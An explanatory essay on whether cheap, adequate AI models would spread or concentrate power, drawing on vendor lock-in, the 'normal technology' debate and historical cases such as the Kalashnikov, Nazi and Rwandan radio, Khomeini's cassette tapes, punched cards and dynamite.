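Running more copies of a model can also make up for lower quality when answers are easy to check. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one correct solution. Computing power therefore remains valuable even if everyone has the same model. Kannegieter suggests that OpenAI's $500 billion plan to build data centres is partly a hedge against models becoming commodities.

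### Staying ahead without the best model

A company that once had the best model can keep its customers after rivals catch up. Suppose a firm pays that company $100,000 a year for AI, and a rival offers an equally good model for $70,000. Switching would save the firm $30,000 a year, but moving its data, rewriting its software and retraining its staff would cost $80,000, so it would take almost three years to break even. Many firms would stay, which lets the original company keep charging more without having a better model.

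Being widely used can also give a product an advantage. Clicks help a search engine learn which results are useful, so the most popular engine has the most clicks to learn from. Mehta's 2024 ruling cites a 2020 Google study, which found that the company could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. Users are evidently slow to leave when quality falls, at least if they don't notice or don't know of a better alternative.

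Lock-in may benefit a supplier more than the company whose name is on the product. Teece cites IBM's personal computer, launched in 1981, as fairly ordinary technology that became very successful, and he thought it might have permanently overtaken Apple. But other manufacturers copied the IBM PC, and their machines needed Microsoft's operating system to run the same programs. Microsoft became dominant, and IBM sold its personal computer business in 2005.

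A company can usually replace an AI model easily, but an assistant that has stored the company's messages, customer records and procedures is much harder to replace, even if its model is ordinary.

### Could better agents remove these limits?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and organisations to use them. Better models speed up only some of this work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

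Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI model doesn't give anyone power over the world until someone puts it to use, and that courts, regulators and customers can influence how that happens. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that this would remain true even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the obstacles to using it are outside the AI. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

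Critics doubt that earlier technologies are such a good guide. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI agent might be able to redesign an office's procedures. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses the possibility that an AI that became superhuman at coding would also develop general skills and could then advance quickly in other fields with little feedback. If agents could do most of the integration, companies would again have a reason to pay for the best ones.

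Each side has some evidence. The rush to coding agents at Uber suggests that adoption can be fast when workers can change their own habits. But even the best models fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard in November, so agents probably still need supervision. In 2025, OpenAI was sending engineers to work with the machinery maker John Deere and farmers on AI advice about pesticides. That shows how much human help integration needed then, but coding agents have improved a lot since.

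The two views partly concern different obstacles. Suppose a hospital needs 24 months to introduce an AI system: ten to build and connect the software, six to learn how its staff really work, and eight for approval and training. An agent that builds and connects the software ten times as fast cuts the total to 15 months. A better agent that also halves the time needed to learn how staff work cuts it to 12. Even a perfect agent couldn't get it below eight unless regulators and staff also moved faster.

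The hospital may also need the better agent only briefly. It could rent a frontier model to build the system, then use a downloaded one for daily work. A small clinic might gain even more, because it cannot afford the programmers that a large hospital employs.

A fraudster doesn't need approval to use AI, and the Weiyuan police in China took only weeks to adopt DeepSeek's R1. If agents take over the technical work, actors like these could start using adequate AI almost immediately, while the hospital would still have to wait for approval.

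## Did earlier cheap and adequate technologies spread power?

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945), George Orwell suggested that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon of an age is expensive or hard to make, but that when it is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic ones. He thought the musket had made the American and French revolutions possible because people could make a fairly efficient one almost anywhere. Only three or four countries could build an atomic bomb, so he expected power to collect in even fewer hands.

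Orwell allowed for exceptions to his rule, and he thought a simple weapon would help the weak only until the strong found a way to counter it. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Jay Stanley (2025) applied the rule to language models. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, it reminded him of a tank, because only a few giant companies could build anything like it. The spread of models that run on ordinary computers has since given him some hope that language models will turn out more like muskets.

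We can test the rule on four older technologies that were good enough in their day: a rifle, radio, the cassette tape and the punched card.

### A rifle that was less accurate but rarely failed

The Kalashnikov is less accurate than comparable rifles, has a shorter range and is less safe for the person firing it. Small Arms Survey's *What Price the Kalashnikov* (2007) attributes its popularity to its simplicity and its ability to keep working after rough treatment. It is simple because the Soviet Union wanted a rifle that soldiers could use and repair in the Arctic with gloves on. A fighter with little training who shoots at close range would probably gain little from a more accurate rifle. By 2007, Kalashnikovs made up 50 to 100 million of the world's estimated 875 million firearms.

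The Soviet army was the first to adopt the rifle, in 1948, and tried to keep it secret. Law, Avant and colleagues (2021) discuss its history in *Roundtable XII-14*, a set of reviews of a book by the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin. Stalin thought the rifle gave his army an advantage, so the Soviet Union didn't give it even to its North Korean allies during the Korean War. It came to the world's attention in 1956, when Soviet troops put down an uprising in Hungary and newspapers printed a photo of an insurgent holding one. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, then used the rifle to win allies. Within a few years, factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making it, and Yugoslavia had worked out how to copy it. The rifle had always been simple, but it spread quickly only after the Soviet Union decided to share it.

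The economist Phillip Killicoat, in *Weaponomics*, collected Kalashnikov prices from press and field reports to study what determines them. The 326 prices that Small Arms Survey analysed, from 115 countries between 1986 and 2005, ranged from $12 in Angola to $6,000 in Japan. Rifles cost more where governments were effective. They cost about $200 less in African countries than elsewhere, even after allowing for income and the quality of government, probably because smugglers can easily cross many African borders. They were also cheaper where neighbouring governments spent more on their armies, perhaps because those armies lost weapons or gave them to rebels across the border.

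Countries with cheaper rifles had a higher risk of civil war. Small Arms Survey estimates that a 10% rise in the average price would cut the risk by about 0.5%, the same as a 0.5% rise in income per person. By this estimate, a 1% change in income affects the risk about 20 times as much as a 1% change in rifle prices, though rifle prices can change much faster.

In Iraq, a Kalashnikov cost $80 to $150 before the invasion of 2003, then $50 to $80 after the army collapsed and people seized its stockpiles. By 2006, it cost $400 to $800. Because war can raise prices as people arm themselves, or lower them by leaving spare weapons behind, it is hard to tell how far cheap rifles cause wars. Killicoat tried several statistical methods to separate cause from effect, and still found a link between cheap rifles and war. But Small Arms Survey's *Price Watch* (2013) cautions that most research on arms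 prices has relied on second-hand data, often from the press.

Rebels have also become more successful. Law and colleagues report that Cronin's book cites a study in which rebels won 34.9% of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55% after 1950. Cronin doesn't credit the rifle alone. Colonial empires were breaking up in the second period, and the Cold War superpowers gave many rebels money, training and weapons. Governments benefited too, and armed forces in more than 80 countries have the rifle.

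Still, a cheap rifle probably helps rebels more than governments, because rebels can choose where to fight. If a government has 50,000 soldiers to protect 1,000 villages, it can put 50 in each. A band of 500 rebels with equally good rifles then outnumbers the defenders of any village it attacks by ten to one. The Kalashnikov therefore fits Orwell's rule fairly well.

### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

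A radio set only has to make speech understandable, and fairly cheap sets could do that by the 1930s. But owning a set doesn't let the owner broadcast. The German state controlled political news on the radio both before and after the Nazis took power, so economists could study how opposite messages affected much the same audience.

In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues compared places with and without good radio reception, using differences in reception caused by geography rather than people's politics. Between 1930 and early 1933, when political news was hostile to the Nazis, radio reduced their share of the vote. After the Nazis took over the radio, one month of their broadcasts undid the whole effect.

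In the published version of the study, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) also found that radio then helped the Nazis recruit party members, and later led ordinary people to commit anti-Semitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. This later effect was strongest where anti-Semitism had historically been common and reversed where it had been rare, so even a government with a monopoly on broadcasting couldn't persuade everyone. Listeners could also tune in to foreign stations, though the Nazis made this a crime in 1939.

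In Rwanda, the radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the genocide of 1994. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not others. Yanagizawa (2009), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared these villages, using prosecutions to measure participation in the violence. In the final version, published as Yanagizawa-Drott, he attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or roughly 10% of the violence. Militia violence also rose in neighbouring villages, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. People who never heard the station may have joined in because others nearby did.

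The study measured who could receive the station, not who listened. Some people with good reception had no radio, and others may have listened elsewhere. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* also raises the political scientist Scott Straus's argument that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Comparing villages can't disprove this, because all of them were in a country with militias and a civil war. Even if the study's estimate is right, about 90% of the violence would have happened without the station.

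In both countries, cheap radio sets gave the most power to whoever controlled the transmitter. Orwell made a similar point in 1945, writing that people had once expected radio to promote international understanding, but it had become a way to insulate nations from one another.

### Khomeini's cassettes

Cassette recorders, unlike radio sets, let their owners copy a message and pass it on. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the opposition to Iran's Shah from exile, couldn't speak on Iranian radio, so his supporters distributed his speeches on tape. Time's *The Ayatullah's Hit Parade* reported that the tapes had circulated secretly in Iran for years. Supporters recorded most of them in France and smuggled them in. By the 1979 revolution, street vendors were selling them openly in Tehran and villages for about $1.25 each. A distributor with the latest speech could make $50 a day, so even people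 who didn't care about the message had a reason to spread it.

The sound got worse with each copy, but a sermon only has to be intelligible. Better equipment would have made the tapes more pleasant to hear but not much more useful. The tapes were also very hard to suppress. Police can silence a radio station by seizing its transmitter, but if they confiscate 90% of 20,000 tapes, people can make ten copies of each of the remaining 2,000 and have more than before.

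Communists and secular liberals could copy tapes just as easily, but the Shah had suppressed their parties. He had less success suppressing the religious opposition, which had thousands of mosques with preachers and regular audiences. The revolutionaries also used jokes, songs, leaflets, graffiti, cartoons and posters, which MERIP's *Revolutionary Posters and Cultural Signs* groups with tapes as the revolution's "small media". It is hard to say how much the tapes contributed, because there is no obvious group of similar towns without tapes for comparison.

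The revolution brought down a powerful monarch, which fits Orwell's rule. But the new government took over national radio and television, and Iranians who opposed it had to pass messages around in secret. Tapes had helped one organisation win power without spreading it to everyone who owned a recorder.

### Punched cards

A punched card stores facts about a person as holes, for example in one position for "married" and another for "single". A machine can count or sort the cards. They hold only crude categories, but a census needs little more. According to Heide (2009), the US Census Office was the only user of punched cards when it introduced them for the census of 1890.

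The United States soon used them to govern a colony. The Philippine census of 1903 recorded details such as "name of tribe" and "material of house" (Library of Congress, 2021). Officials shipped seven million cards to Washington for processing. A clerk taking ten seconds to sort each card by hand would need almost ten years of full-time work to sort them all once, and answering many new questions would require sorting them again.

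The same machines could also help a government support people. The blog post *An Unexpected Answer* says that the American Social Security system couldn't have started in 1936 without them. In either case, they were most useful to organisations with millions of records. A household or a small political group had few records to sort, so it would have gained almost nothing even from a free machine.

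Historians disagree about how much IBM's machines helped the Nazis. Within months of Hitler coming to power in 1933, IBM's German subsidiary won a large contract for a national census that recorded religion, according to the magazine *Significance*. Edwin Black argues in *IBM and the Holocaust* that the machines let Hitler automate the persecution of Jews and were the reason the Nazis found them so quickly.

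But Kistermann (1997), in *Locating the victims*, had already argued that neither punched cards nor the censuses were used to find victims. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* also rejects the idea that finding them depended on modern technology. The government could use punched-card machines to count the Jews in a particular German city, but officials found individuals through paper records from Jewish communities, churches, tax offices and the police. They also forced Jews to register, and many neighbours denounced them, much as informers later helped the Stasi. About three-quarters of the six million Jews who died lived in Poland, the Baltic countries and the Soviet Union, where the Germans would not have found such machines even for a census.

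The SS did use the machines to manage concentration camps from 1942. Administrators could use them to find out which camps had tailors, for example, and send some to camps that needed more. The machines made a murderous state better organised, but the killing didn't depend on them.

### Why different people gained

A government can control a technology more easily if people can't copy it or use it without leaving a trace. Stanley gives the photocopier as an example. Soviet dissidents used it to spread forbidden texts, and Daniel Ellsberg used it to leak secret American documents about the Vietnam War. But manufacturers can make a copier leave marks that link each page to a particular machine, which makes copying dangerous.

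Some cheap products also stay connected to their maker. In Law and colleagues' roundtable, the political scientist Jennifer Spindel notes that drones from the Chinese company DJI sent the company their location at every launch, while Alfred Nobel had no such information about who used his dynamite. Partly for this reason, Stanley hopes that people will be able to run good AI models on their own hardware.

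A state can usually afford more of a cheap technology than its opponents can, but how much it benefits from having more varies. The Shah could have produced millions of tapes, but he would still have lacked preachers whom people trusted. With punched cards, the state could benefit from more machines because it already had records on millions of people. A cheap technology therefore seems most likely to weaken a government when its opponents already have whatever else they need to benefit from it and can use it without the government's help.

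### Why violent groups adopt some technologies

Orwell thought cheap weapons could harm ordinary people as well as help them. If the atomic bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, he wrote, it might have ended the centralised police state, but it might also have "plunged us back into barbarism".

Cronin's *Power to the People* (2020) explains why terrorists and rebels adopt some technologies and not others. In what she calls a closed technological revolution, governments or experts control access to the technology, as with nuclear weapons. In an open one, private individuals can buy it, change it and invent new uses for it. Violent groups then choose technologies that are cheap, simple, portable and useful for several purposes, and it helps if the technology is also a powerful symbol, like the Kalashnikov on Mozambique's flag. Cronin thinks the present revolution, which includes drones and AI,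 is unusually open. In his introduction to the roundtable, the historian Randall Law calls AI, 3D printers and drones the modern equivalents of dynamite.

Alfred Nobel developed dynamite for industry in the 1860s. Armies had little use for it because it was too unstable for long-range artillery, so revolutionaries learned to use it before soldiers did. Nobel patented it, but competitors soon sold similar explosives, and as many as 125 varieties appeared. Governments hesitated to restrict these explosives because mines and railways wanted them. Russian and Irish revolutionaries and anarchists in many countries used dynamite in bombs, but the bombings rarely brought them to power. The Russian group Narodnaya Volya killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb in 1881, and his son responded by giving the police more power.

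Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, objects that Cronin neglects how the same technologies help governments do harm. Cronin replies that her book is mainly about groups outside government, though it also describes abuses by states. Avant also points out that the qualities attracting violent groups to a technology, such as low cost and ease of use, attract everyone else too, so it is hard to regulate the technology without losing its benefits. The governments that hesitated to restrict dynamite faced the same difficulty.

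Terrorists may also be slower to adopt new technology than Cronin's examples suggest. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* notes that most terrorist groups are not very innovative, because trying new methods is expensive and risky. It predicts that AI will matter most in areas such as propaganda, recruitment and keeping an organisation running. Broekaert and Clarke think it is still unclear what drives terrorists to adopt new technology. War on the Rocks predicts that violent groups will like open-weight models, despite their being weaker than the best models, because they are free and outside the leading AI companies' security controls.

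### The problem with famous examples

The Kalashnikov and Khomeini's tapes are famous because of what happened after people adopted them. Many other cheap technologies changed little, and few people write about them. Avant asks why Cronin concentrated on dynamite and the Kalashnikov. Cronin answers that she wanted to explain two technologies with an exceptional effect, not conduct a "randomized examination of all lethal technologies". She did look at some less popular explosives, including guncotton and gelignite.

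To see why the failures matter, imagine 100 weapons, 80 of them cheap and simple. Ten become popular with rebels, and eight of those ten are cheap and simple. So are 72 of the 90 that don't become popular. The share is 80% in both groups, so being cheap and simple made no difference to a weapon's popularity. Someone who studied only the ten popular weapons might wrongly conclude that rebels prefer cheap, simple ones.

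The radio studies avoid part of this problem by comparing places within one country. But economists chose Germany and Rwanda because terrible things happened there. The results are good evidence about those two cases, but not about how often hateful broadcasts have such effects elsewhere.

A famous success can also make people forget a technology's other uses. Stanley credits the printing press with breaking the medieval Catholic Church's near-monopoly on reading, interpreting and publishing texts. But the Church used the press too. By 1455, printers in Mainz, probably including Johannes Gutenberg, were producing indulgences, Church documents that reduced the punishment for sins, often in return for money. Martin Luther's attack on indulgences spread across Germany in print more than 60 years later.
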